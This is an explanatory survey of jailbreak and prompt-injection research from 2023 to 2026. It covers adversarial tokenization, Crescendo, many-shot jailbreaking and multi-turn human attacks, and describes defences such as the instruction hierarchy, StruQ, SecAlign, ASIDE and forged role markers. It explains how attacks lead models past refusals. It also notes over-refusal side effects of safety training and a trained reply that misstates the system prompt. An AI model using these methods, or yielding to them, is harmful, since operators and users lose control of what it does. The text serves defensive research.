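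A classifier with a rate of 0% can still be a poor guard. The Unigram classifier for prompt injection caught only 35.6% of the original messages, while the one with byte-pair encoding caught 62.2%, and still about 61% after the attack. Schulz and colleagues also cite a separate attack of this kind that targets Unigram tokenizers, including the one in Meta's Prompt Guard 2, although the main model often can't fully understand the altered text.

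### Adversarial tokenization

An attack can also change the tokens without changing any letters. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which Llama 3's tokenizer splits into "p" and "enguin". The tokens "peng" and "uin" spell the same word, but the model would not normally receive it in that form.

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and Ahia, 2025) found that models trained to follow instructions can still process such sequences well. On 20 tests, they kept up to 93.4% of their performance when the text was split into tokens at random, and up to 90.8% when every character was a separate token. Stronger models tended to lose less performance.

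Refusals were less robust. Geh and colleagues searched for unusual tokenizations of harmful requests and scored the replies with StrongREJECT, which gives useless answers a low score. On one set of requests, Llama 3's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.52. They then gave the same tokenizations to two guard models. On the largest of their three sets, Llama Guard missed 16.2% of the requests, up from 3.3% with normal tokens. Google's ShieldGemma missed 63.3%, but it had missed 53.3% even with normal tokens.

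The attacker has to supply the tokens directly, which an ordinary chat box doesn't allow. A service that accepts tokens can convert them back to text and tokenize it again normally. Geh and colleagues warn that this may lose information, because many tokenizers have several tokens for the same string. Neither accepting only text nor retokenizing protects an open model that attackers run on their own computers.

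Geh and colleagues trace the problem to what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalisation, and suggest making safety part of pretraining.

An option that takes less computation is to vary how text is split into tokens during later training, as Jain and colleagues proposed in 2023. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on word puzzles. After ordinary training, its accuracy was 94%, but this fell to 6.1% when an attacker chose the worst way to split the text. After training with random splits, the model kept 69.6% accuracy under attack and ran no slower. The experiment measured only puzzle accuracy, so it doesn't show whether this training helps a model refuse the requests it should.

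Li and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests containing broken-up and misspelled words, then tried up to 200 random disguises on each of 200 new requests. The attacks' success rate against Gemma 3 4B fell from 14% to 1.5%, but the model refused 66.8% of harmless requests, up from 6%. It seemed to have learned to refuse in general. Another training method, which shows the model a better and a worse reply to each request, avoided this side effect but did not reliably stop the attacks.

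Two other measures did better in the same tests. Llama Guard 3, placed in front of Llama 3.1 8B as an input filter, reduced the attacks' success rate from 37% to 10% and raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.8 percentage points. When Qwen3 4B reasoned in writing before it answered, the attacks' success rate fell from 5.5% to 1.5%. Li and colleagues think the model reconstructs the meaning of the broken words as it reasons, before it decides whether to refuse.

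## Multi-step jailbreaks, 2023–2026: how a conversation leads a model to what it would refuse

Multi-step jailbreaks use plainly written messages that each look harmless, so a filter for disguised text finds nothing. The model reads the whole conversation each time it replies, so earlier messages can change how it answers the next one.

### An invented exchange

In *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT* (April 2023), Li, Guo and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT reveal people's e-mail addresses. They compared a direct question with two kinds of jailbreak. In the simpler one, they sent ChatGPT a jailbreak prompt and asked their question after it responded. In the multi-step version, they also made up part of the conversation. In the same way, a customer of the online grocer could paste in a transcript in which the shop assistant has already agreed to discuss pineapples.

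The researchers tested 88 frequent addresses and 100 rare ones. For the frequent addresses, the direct question produced no correct answers on the first try, the simple jailbreak produced 26 (30%) and the multi-step version 37 (42%). Taking the most common of several answers raised the multi-step result to 52 (59%).

For the rare addresses, the multi-step version produced an answer in 97 of 100 cases, and every answer was wrong. The attack overcame ChatGPT's refusals, but ChatGPT could not supply the addresses, so it made them up. A judge that checked only for refusals would have reported a 97% success rate.

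### Crescendo

An attacker can also build a conversation history from the model's real replies. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan of Microsoft named this method Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (April 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025). The attacker starts with a general question about the topic, then repeatedly asks the model to expand or rewrite part of its last reply. Each request goes slightly further than the one before.

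Suppose a customer asks the shop assistant which tropical fruits have an unusual skin. The assistant follows its instructions not to name the pineapple, but it mentions a fruit with spikes and a leafy crown. The customer asks for more about "the last one", then asks how people prepare it, and then asks for all of that as a titled recipe card. He never names or describes the fruit. Those details are in the assistant's replies, so a filter that reads only his messages finds very little.

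Those replies are also part of the text that the model continues. By the fourth request, the conversation contains several paragraphs about the fruit under the assistant's role marker, and a recipe is a natural next step. An output filter would still block the recipe card if it contained the word "pineapple".

Russinovich and colleagues compare Crescendo to the foot-in-the-door technique from psychology, which makes people more likely to agree to a large request by first getting them to agree to a small one. The comparison fits the pattern of requests, but it doesn't show that a model complies for the same reasons as a person.

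The researchers first ran the attack by hand on seven systems: ChatGPT with GPT-4, two versions of Google's Gemini, Claude 2 and 3, and Llama 2 and 3. They chose ten forbidden tasks and allowed themselves up to four attempts at each. When a model refused, they usually edited the message and sent it again. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of system and task, although an output filter on Gemini caught the reply in two of those 69. The tasks ranged from a recipe for an illegal drug to a rant full of swearing, so some successes were far more dangerous than others.

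### What the earlier steps contribute

Russinovich and colleagues measured the effect of the earlier steps by removing some of them from a short conversation with Llama 2 70B Chat. The first request was for a history of swearing in English, the second for a history of one swear word, and the third for a paragraph using "it", meaning that word. Llama 2 usually began with "Sure" when it complied and with "I" when it refused, so the researchers used the probabilities of these openings to estimate how likely it was to comply.

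| Conversation | Estimated compliance with the last request |
|---|---|
| Second request only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, but the third names the word | under 1% |

The first request made a large difference, although it was the most harmless of the three. But a gradual approach was not enough. In the last row, Llama 2 almost always refused when the final request named the word. The researchers took this as evidence for relying on the model's own output instead of stating the task. Another possible reason is that safety training had taught Llama 2 to refuse requests containing certain words, in which case "it" worked partly by hiding the word.

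They also added the model's second reply to the conversation one sentence at a time. Compliance became more likely as the text grew, except when a sentence acknowledged that the word was controversial. The probability of compliance still reached 100% when they removed the most influential sentence, so no single phrase was responsible. These results come from one conversation about swearing with a model from 2023, and they cover only how the replies began.

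### Automating the conversation

The researchers then wrote a program, Crescendomation, in which GPT-4 writes the attacker's messages. In each round, GPT-4 bases its next message on a summary of the conversation and a judge's score for the last reply. If the target model refuses, the program deletes that exchange from the target's conversation but keeps a record of it for GPT-4. The deletion helps the attacker because refusals left in the conversation make further refusals more likely, as the mixture theorem of Wolf and colleagues also predicts.

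The program ran ten times on each request, with up to ten rounds per run. The researchers used 50 requests from AdvBench, a common test set, to compare it with four other attacks. PAIR uses a language model to keep rewriting a single prompt. Contextual Interaction Attack prepares a series of questions leading up to the request, and Chain of Attack adjusts its messages during the conversation. Many-shot jailbreaking uses one long prompt full of invented exchanges.

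| Attack | GPT-4, average per run | GPT-4, at least one success | Gemini Pro, average per run | Gemini Pro, at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

Chain of Attack has the same figure in both columns because the researchers used its default settings and did not run it ten times. Crescendo's advantage on GPT-4 is 16 to 34 percentage points. The paper's summary gives it as 29% to 61%, which is the gap as a share of Crescendo's own success rate.

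GPT-4 also judged the replies. A second GPT-4 check corrected cases where the first had found that a reply fulfilled the task but had not marked it as a success. The researchers themselves reviewed only the highest-scoring replies, so some of the others marked as successes may have been misjudged.

Messages that worked on one model often worked on another, even though some referred to replies the second model had never given. But they worked less well than messages written for the second model, and they almost always failed on two of the 15 tasks tested. Adapting to the model's actual replies therefore helped, at least on the harder tasks.

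The researchers also tested two defences that add safety reminders around every user message, much as the sandwich defence repeats the operator's instructions. The reminders reduced the attack's success on some of the harder tasks but had little effect on others, such as political misinformation. Allowing more rounds and more rewording after refusals restored part of the attack's lost success. In Russinovich and Salem (2025), *Crescendo*, two of the researchers wrote that they knew of no defence against multi-turn jailbreaks except output filters. Other researchers have since built defences that examine the whole conversation.

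Microsoft's team had reported the attack to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft itself before publishing, and one of these companies worked with the team to improve its filters.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

Anil, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking in 2024. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers questions it should refuse, and puts the real question at the end. For example, if a shop's AI assistant is supposed to refuse questions about pineapples, a customer could paste in a hundred exchanges in which an assistant answers them, then ask how much a pineapple costs.

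This uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. The same ability lets an operator show a model a few sorted customer reviews and have it sort the rest. If the prompt contains enough examples of an assistant that answers everything, the model continues that pattern too.

Many-shot jailbreaking became practical when models began to accept very long prompts. Russinovich and colleagues found that the task and the 128 examples its inventors recommended came to about 33,000 tokens, while the standard GPT-4 of the time accepted 8,000. They had to use a version with a larger limit and cut the examples to 100.

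The effect grows in a regular way with the number of examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) confirmed on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that it follows a power law, as Anil and colleagues had reported. If *p* is the probability of the forbidden reply after *n* examples, a simple form of the law is

−log *p* = *C* × *n*^(−α)

where *C* and α depend on the model and the kind of request. Suppose that α is 0.5 and that, after one example, the shop assistant has a one in a million chance of giving a particular forbidden reply. Each time the customer uses four times as many examples, −log *p* halves.

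| Examples | Probability of the forbidden reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 3.2% |
| 64 | 17.8% |
| 256 | 42.2% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a model can look safe in a test with a few examples and fail with a few hundred. Researchers can also use the law to estimate how a model would respond to a prompt longer than it can accept.

Many-shot jailbreaking and Crescendo both fill the model's context with compliant replies. The attacker writes these replies in a many-shot prompt, while the target model writes them in Crescendo. Many-shot prompts also contain openly forbidden material, which an input filter can recognise.

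### Human attackers

Many defences of the time worked well against automated attacks that used a single message. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they also worked against people who could have a conversation with the model. The team at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, hired experienced attackers and gave them a chat window like ChatGPT's. One of the researchers was Riley Goodside, whose posts had made prompt injection widely known in 2022.

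In a comparison on four defences, human attackers succeeded far more often than six automated attacks. *M2S* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human success rate was over 70% on HarmBench, a common set of harmful requests, while strong defences had held automated single-message attacks to single digits.

The researchers also tested a model trained with machine unlearning, a method meant to remove dangerous knowledge. The attackers still obtained biology information that could be misused, which suggests that unlearning had made the knowledge harder to reach but had not completely removed it.

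After removing sensitive and export-controlled information, the team published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 messages from the attackers, or about five per conversation. The collection leaves out failed attempts, so nobody can use it to calculate how often an attack works.

The comparison shows that a defence can do well in automated tests and still fail against a skilled person. It doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the conversation, since the human attackers also had expertise and could change their approach after a refusal. Ha and colleagues point out that such attacks take a lot of skilled labour, which makes them expensive to run in large numbers.

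### Gradual context or repeated tries

Researchers disagree about why a conversation succeeds where a single request fails. One explanation is that the earlier messages change how the model interprets the last one. If so, a defence has to follow how a conversation develops. The other, which *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) stresses, is that a conversation gives the attacker more chances. In that case, limiting the number of tries could be just as effective.

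Bullwinkel and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied how gradual context affects a model's internal activity. They trained a classifier on that activity for equal numbers of harmless and harmful single requests, then applied it to Crescendo conversations. They argue that the small steps keep the model representing the conversation as harmless. But a classifier trained on single requests might misclassify longer conversations, so this kind of evidence needs support from experiments that change the conversation itself.

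Li, Wulianghai and colleagues carried out such experiments in *SoK* (August 2026), a survey of 45 multi-turn methods, including some that split a task across separate conversations. One experiment compared three ways of making the same harmful requests. The first was to ask directly. The second, persistence, was to keep asking in slightly different words after each refusal. The third, FITD, named after the foot-in-the-door technique, was to start with safe related topics and gradually move to more sensitive ones.

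| Model | Direct request | Persistence | Gradual approach (FITD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Persistence used about as many messages as FITD but succeeded only slightly more often than a single request. This is good evidence that a longer conversation doesn't by itself weaken a model's refusals. But it is a poor test of repeated tries, because earlier refusals stayed in the conversation and made further refusals more likely. To get the best chance from each try, an attacker would start a new conversation or edit the refused message, as Russinovich and colleagues did.

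In another experiment, the researchers varied only the questions that came before the final request. They used the same number of questions each time, drawn from an existing collection that rates how malicious each question is. One version used steadily more malicious questions, another repeated mild questions, and the third used questions from all levels in random order.

| Model | Rising order | Mild questions repeated | Random order |
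|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues write that gradual escalation did best on every model, but their figures show ties on three of the seven. With the two Vicuna models, repeating mild questions worked just as well as escalating. The clearest support for escalation comes from Llama 3, where it was 34 points ahead of the next best version.

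The researchers also varied how fast the questions escalated. Equal steps worked best on average, with a final success rate of 90%. But against Llama 3, equal steps reached only 68%, while a schedule that paused early and made its largest jump at the end reached 96%. Some of these differences may be due to chance or details of the set-up. Against ChatGLM, for example, steadily rising questions succeeded 74% of the time in the earlier experiment and 96% in this one.

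A further test compared a fixed plan, a plan that the program improved using feedback, and a group of language-model agents that revised the plan as they went, all with the same number of turns and retries. Against GPT-4o, the fixed plan succeeded on 54% of requests, the improved plan on 64% and the agents on 82%. The order was the same on the three other models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash, where the rates were 27%, 34% and 47%. The extra success therefore came from better use of the same number of tries, although the three versions differed in several ways.

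### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Repeated tries can still greatly raise the chance of success. If each independent try has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. It rises to about 64% after twenty tries and 92% after fifty.

This assumes every request has the same chance of success. Suppose a tester has twenty requests for the shop assistant. One always succeeds and the other nineteen never do, so the average success rate is again 5%. Trying each request ten times still succeeds on only one of the twenty. When success rates differ between requests, using the average therefore overstates how much repeated tries help.

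In the Crescendo results, PAIR succeeded against GPT-4 in 40% of runs on average. If that chance had been the same for every request, ten runs would have produced at least one success on more than 99% of requests. The actual figure was 76%, because PAIR failed almost every time on some requests. Crescendo reached 98%, so it also worked on requests where PAIR's repeated rewriting had failed.

Crescendo's 98% success rate also comes partly from repeated tries. An attacker limited to one conversation per request would have succeeded 56.2% of the time.

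### Comparing attacks under equal conditions

Published success rates for multi-turn attacks are hard to compare because each attack comes with its own limits and judge. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, May 2026) tested five attacks on the same 159 requests from HarmBench. It first ran each attack with its inventors' settings, which allowed up to 50 interactions with the target model. It then allowed each attack at most ten interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts.

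They also varied the judging. The first two columns below show GPT-4o's results as scored by each attack's usual judge. In the last column, an attack counts as successful only if three different judges agree.

| Attack on GPT-4o | Up to 50 interactions, own judge | Up to 10 interactions, own judge | Up to 10 interactions, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
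| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |

The lower limit reduced the success rates of X-Teaming, Chain of Attack and ActorBreaker by 12 to 36 percentage points across four target models. These attacks can restart with a different plan or go back repeatedly after a refusal, and much of their success came from these extra tries. Crescendo's success rates changed by at most five points, and on three of the four models they rose slightly, probably by chance. Its gradual method needs fewer tries than the others.

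FITD also lost little under the lower limit, but most of its successes disappeared when three judges had to agree. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues measured a 53-point advantage for FITD over persistence on GPT-4o. The real advantage may therefore be smaller, depending on how strict their judge was.

Zhang and colleagues then swapped individual parts of the attacks. When they replaced the part of Crescendo that writes the messages with the equivalent part from the other attacks, the success rate fell substantially. Changing how Crescendo rewrote refused messages, or when it restarted, had a smaller effect. The two strongest attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, both write each message after reading the model's last reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. This supports the idea that the model's replies help the attacker, though the attacks differ in other ways too.

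Another of their experiments is further evidence that repeated tries matter. X-Teaming prepares a list of strategies and uses a new one for each run. Crescendo always follows the same strategy, but random variation in the attacking model's output makes each conversation different. As the researchers allowed more runs, both attacks succeeded on more requests and eventually reached similar rates, so repeating one good strategy was about as effective as using many. Crescendo reached most of its final success rate within the first few runs.

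Zhang and colleagues tested only multi-turn attacks. They did not compare them with a single-message attack retried in a new conversation each time, so their results cannot show exactly how much of the success is due to the conversation. The results do show that extra tries explain much more of ActorBreaker's success than of Crescendo's.

### How much of the conversation the attack needs

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (October 2026), Wei, Lee and Erichson removed the earliest messages from attacks that had already succeeded. They sent the attacker's remaining messages unchanged in a new conversation, and the target model wrote new replies.

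They call the smallest number of final messages that still works the effective horizon. If the original attack reached a score *v* from the judge, and replaying only the last *k* messages gives a score *v*(*k*), the effective horizon is the smallest *k* for which

*v*(*k*) ≥ *v* − ε

where ε is a small allowed loss. Dividing the horizon by the original number of messages gives the share of the attack that was needed. Suppose a customer needed five messages to get a pineapple recipe, and the last two also produce it in a new conversation. The effective horizon is 2, and the share is 0.4.

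The share for a five-message attack would be 0.2 if only the last message mattered and 1 if the model needed the whole conversation. For 111 successful five-message attacks by X-Teaming on Llama 3.3 70B, the average was 0.51, or between two and three messages. Wei, Lee and Erichson found a similar share on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B with TROJail, an attack that uses a specially trained model.

The results for two-message attacks are easier to interpret, since the share can only be 0.5 or 1. The averages were 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail, so the last message was enough on its own in about 54% of cases for X-Teaming and 64% for TROJail. In those cases, the first message was not needed to prepare the model, although the attacker may have needed the model's first reply to write the second message.

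These figures may understate how much context an attack needs. The researchers tried several lengths and recorded the shortest that worked, so one lucky reply to a short version would make the horizon look shorter than it is. They acknowledge that repeating the replays would give more reliable estimates. The result also depends on the judge and on how large a drop in score they allow.

Even so, the experiment weakens the strongest form of each explanation. Many attacks succeed without their full build-up, but most of the longer ones fail when only the final message is sent. The earlier messages can also help the attacker work out what to ask, even when the attack would then succeed without them.

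In the study, X-Teaming succeeded within five turns on 80.5% of 159 HarmBench requests against Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024. Its rate was lower against three models released in 2026, at 46.5% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 23.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 13.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Continuing the failed conversations for up to five more turns raised the rate against GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.0%.

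## Training models to rank instructions, 2024–2026

From 2024, researchers tried to train models to rank instructions, because warnings and delimiters in the prompt did not reliably make them follow the right instruction when a message contradicted the system prompt. However, a customer who leads the shop assistant to a pineapple recipe one question at a time may never openly contradict the grocer.

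### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued that models often gave text from users and third parties the same priority as the operator's system message. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the system message first, then the user's messages, then the model's own earlier output, and tool output last.

The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If a customer asks the shop assistant to answer in Spanish, it should comply, because the grocer's rules don't forbid it. Wallace and colleagues call such an instruction aligned. An instruction is misaligned if it opposes the system message or is unrelated to the product's purpose. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can carry on without following it, and otherwise refuse.

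To make aligned examples, the researchers had a language model write requests with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them up. They put the parts at different ranks, for instance the request for a poem in the system message and the language in the user's message. They then trained a model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message.

To produce training examples of conflicting instructions, a model wrote system messages containing rules, then user messages designed to make a model break them. The training answer was usually what the model would have said if it had never seen the user's instruction. For example, if the system message banned pineapples, a customer who claimed that the manager had lifted the ban would get the same answer as one who had not mentioned the manager.

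Tasks such as translation needed stricter treatment, because the model should translate any instructions in the text instead of following them. The researchers added a warning to the prompt, collected the model's answers, and discarded those in which the attack had worked anyway. They then trained the model to give the remaining answers when the prompt did not include the warning.

They also trained the model to keep its system message secret while still answering simple questions about it, such as whether it could use a browser. In one example, a user asks what the first message of the chat contains, and the desired reply is that the user's question is the first message, which is untrue if a system message came before it.

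The trained model resisted attacks better than a version trained without these examples, by up to 63% for attempts to extract the system message. Resistance rose by up to 34% against types of attack that the researchers left out of the training. Explaining the hierarchy in the system message, without any training, helped much less.

Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, even though the training data contained none. The ranking alone can't easily explain this, because the test jailbreaks were in the system message, which had the highest rank.

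Needless refusals also increased, mainly on two tests designed to provoke them. One consisted of permitted questions about the system message, and the other of harmless requests wrapped in text that looked like a jailbreak. Wallace and colleagues did not expect ordinary users to notice much difference, and thought more training data would solve the problem. They also warned that powerful attacks would probably still work.

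### Later training and harder tests

Needless refusals are a persistent problem because a model can pass many security tests by refusing everything. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of training tasks from OpenAI designed to prevent this shortcut. Its ranking adds a level for developer messages between system messages and user messages.

They define the ranking with sets of replies. *B*₀ contains every possible reply, and *C*ᵢ contains the replies that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, counting from the highest rank. At each step,

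*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one reply belongs to both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if none does

In the grocer's case, the ban limits the assistant to the set of replies that don't mention pineapples. If the customer asks for Spanish, the set shrinks to those in Spanish. If he orders the assistant to name the spiky fruit, no reply can satisfy both him and the grocer, so his order doesn't change the set.

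Each training task has a simple high-ranking rule, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret, and a short program that checks whether the reply obeys it. Another model, with its safety training removed, writes a message that conflicts with the rule. It tests the message on the model in training and revises it based on the result, so the attacks become harder to resist as the model improves. In some tasks, the message only looks like an attack, and a refusal counts as a failure.

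The table compares GPT-5 Mini before and after this training. Except in the last two rows, the figures show how often the model followed the higher-ranking instruction.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Tensor Trust attacks on a developer message | 76% | 91% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
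| Harmless versions of Tensor Trust requests, answered correctly | 91% | 90% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

The training hardly affected scores in science and mathematics, but the last row shows a small loss in the quality of ordinary conversation. When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalise needless refusals, average resistance to attacks rose slightly further, to 95.7%, but the model's helpfulness score on a set of safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

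The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their prompts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5 Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, although they made more attempts per task against the trained version (an average of 52, compared with 33). When a second copy of the trained model checked the replies, their success rate fell to 7.1%. Other teams have since run their own adaptive tests on trained defences.

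Older defences placed in the prompt added little once the model had been trained. The sandwich defence made the original GPT-5 Mini more resistant while slightly reducing its ability. With the trained model, such defences improved resistance less and reduced ability more, and some reduced both.

Most of these tests involve a conflict between two ranks, but an AI agent may receive instructions from many sources. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested thirteen models on conflicts with many ranks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 42.7% accuracy, and GPT-5.4 reached 39.4%. Human checks of the benchmark suggested that a score of at least about 80% was possible. OpenAI had reported over 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with two ranks, such as protecting the system prompt, but those tasks differed in more than the number of ranks, so the gap can't be attributed to ranks alone.

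This may be partly because models get little practice with long rankings. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a method for five ranks, reports that no published training method had covered more than three or four.

### StruQ and SecAlign

Other researchers made a simpler distinction, between instructions and data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gave the model two channels, one for the developer's instruction and one for the data it should work on. The model should never follow an instruction in the data channel. The idea comes from the remedy for SQL injection, but the model has to learn the separation.

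StruQ combines a program that formats the input with a model trained on that format. The program puts reserved tokens around the instruction and the data, and deletes anything in the data that could produce those tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, in case one deletion creates new text that also needs deleting. Half of the training examples are ordinary, and most of the others have an extra instruction hidden in the data, sometimes after a fake answer to the original task. In every example, the training answer responds only to the developer's instruction.

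Researchers tested StruQ on Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, two small open models, by trying to make them print "Hacked!". One of the most effective handwritten attacks used the real delimiters to make the task look finished, then added a new instruction. The table shows how often this attack succeeded against Llama with StruQ and with some of the older prompt-based defences.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
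|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Delimiters around the data | 85% |
| Warning before the data | 83% |
| Reminder after the data | 39% |
| StruQ | 0% |

HackAPrompt did not measure how much such defences help. In this test, a warning helped little and a reminder after the data worked clearly better, but the test covered only one attack on a small model from 2023.

StruQ hardly affected the quality of the models' ordinary answers, and no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time. Automated searches for effective wording succeeded more often. One that uses a second language model to rewrite the attack succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral. Zou and colleagues' search for gibberish strings, which needs access to the model's internals, succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

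Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, attributed this weakness to the training goal. StruQ's training makes the secure answer more likely but never shows the model the insecure one. SecAlign gives it both: the answer to the developer's instruction, *s*, and the answer to the injected instruction, *i*. The two methods minimise different quantities:

StruQ: −log *p*(*s*)

SecAlign: −log σ(β × [log(*p*(*s*)/*p*₀(*s*)) − log(*p*(*i*)/*p*₀(*i*))])

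Here *p* is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and *p*₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model can depart from its original probabilities.

Suppose training doubles the probability of the secure answer, which follows the developer's instruction. StruQ's loss falls by the same amount whatever happens to the insecure answer, which follows the attacker's. In SecAlign, the expression in square brackets rises from 0 to 0.7 if the insecure answer stays as likely as before, but to 3.0 if it becomes ten times less likely. SecAlign therefore trains the model to make the insecure answer less likely as well as to make the secure answer more likely.

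In tests on five models, no handwritten attacks succeeded against SecAlign. Automated attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, under a quarter of their rate against StruQ. *SecAlign* also reported almost no loss of usefulness. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) later presented attacks tailored to defences of this kind.

The training also reduced usefulness more than the first tests had suggested. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to larger models and to agents that use tools. During training, SecAlign had always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's prompt, the last instruction is often the user's legitimate request. When one user asked an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, the agent returned an empty reply.

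Meta-SecAlign moves about half of the injected instructions to the beginning of the data. This change alone raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo, a set of tool-using tasks, from 15.5% to 84.5%. Meta-SecAlign also trains the model on its own earlier answers, since another model's answers can teach it an unfamiliar style. With both changes, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7% with no defence.

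### ASIDE

StruQ and SecAlign don't change the model's design, so the model still has to infer from the surrounding markers whether a word belongs to an instruction or to data. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) changed how each token enters the model. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. "Pineapple" normally has the same embedding in the grocer's rules as in a customer's review.

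ASIDE takes the numbers in a data token's embedding two at a time and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*). If the embedding of "pineapple" begins with 3 and 1 in the grocer's instructions, it begins with −1 and 3 in the review. The rotation preserves the distances between the embeddings of data tokens and adds no parameters to the model. The model then needs some ordinary training to use the rotated embeddings.

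The researchers measured separation by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instructions or the data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. Across six small models, ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over the same models with ordinary markers, without any training on attacks. Injected instructions succeeded almost twice as often when they were given the unrotated embedding, so the rotation itself contributes to the protection.

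ASIDE helped more consistently against indirect injection than against direct injection. On one set of indirect attacks, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On direct attacks, it fell by 8.6 percentage points for Tensor Trust, 9.4 for a password game called Gandalf and 2.7 for a third set, but did not change for a fourth. Zverev and colleagues limited the method to single exchanges in which the software knows in advance which text is data, and left general chatbots to later work.

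### When the attacker is the user

SecAlign assumes that whoever gives the instruction is honest, and Meta-SecAlign explicitly excludes malicious users. Both are therefore mainly defences against indirect injection, such as when an agent reads a hostile web page for an honest user. The instruction hierarchy covers both direct and indirect injection because it also ranks the user below the operator.

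Methods that separate instructions from data can still stop a hostile user if the product treats everything the user writes as data. For example, if a grocer uses a model to sort customer reviews into praise and complaints, the model should never follow instructions in a review, so a method like StruQ is suitable.

The shop assistant, however, has to follow some of a customer's instructions and reject others, as the hierarchy requires. StruQ says its method does not suit chatbots, because users are unlikely to mark which parts of their messages are instructions and which are data. An attacker could also mark his injection as an instruction, so marking would not stop him.

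### Forged role markers

All these defences depend on software that labels text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes correct labelling as a security requirement, because models learn to give text more influence when it carries a privileged label. They can learn this even from training data that nobody designed to teach it, since models in recorded conversations almost always obey the system message.

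An attacker can exploit this by forging a role marker. Each marker has a written form as well as a token number, and the written forms are public for open models. If the grocer's software uses the same tokenizer for markers and customers' messages, the tokenizer may convert a marker typed by a customer into the real one. The customer can then end his own message and begin another that appears to come from the grocer and lifts the ban on pineapples. The model receives the same token numbers that the grocer's software would have produced.

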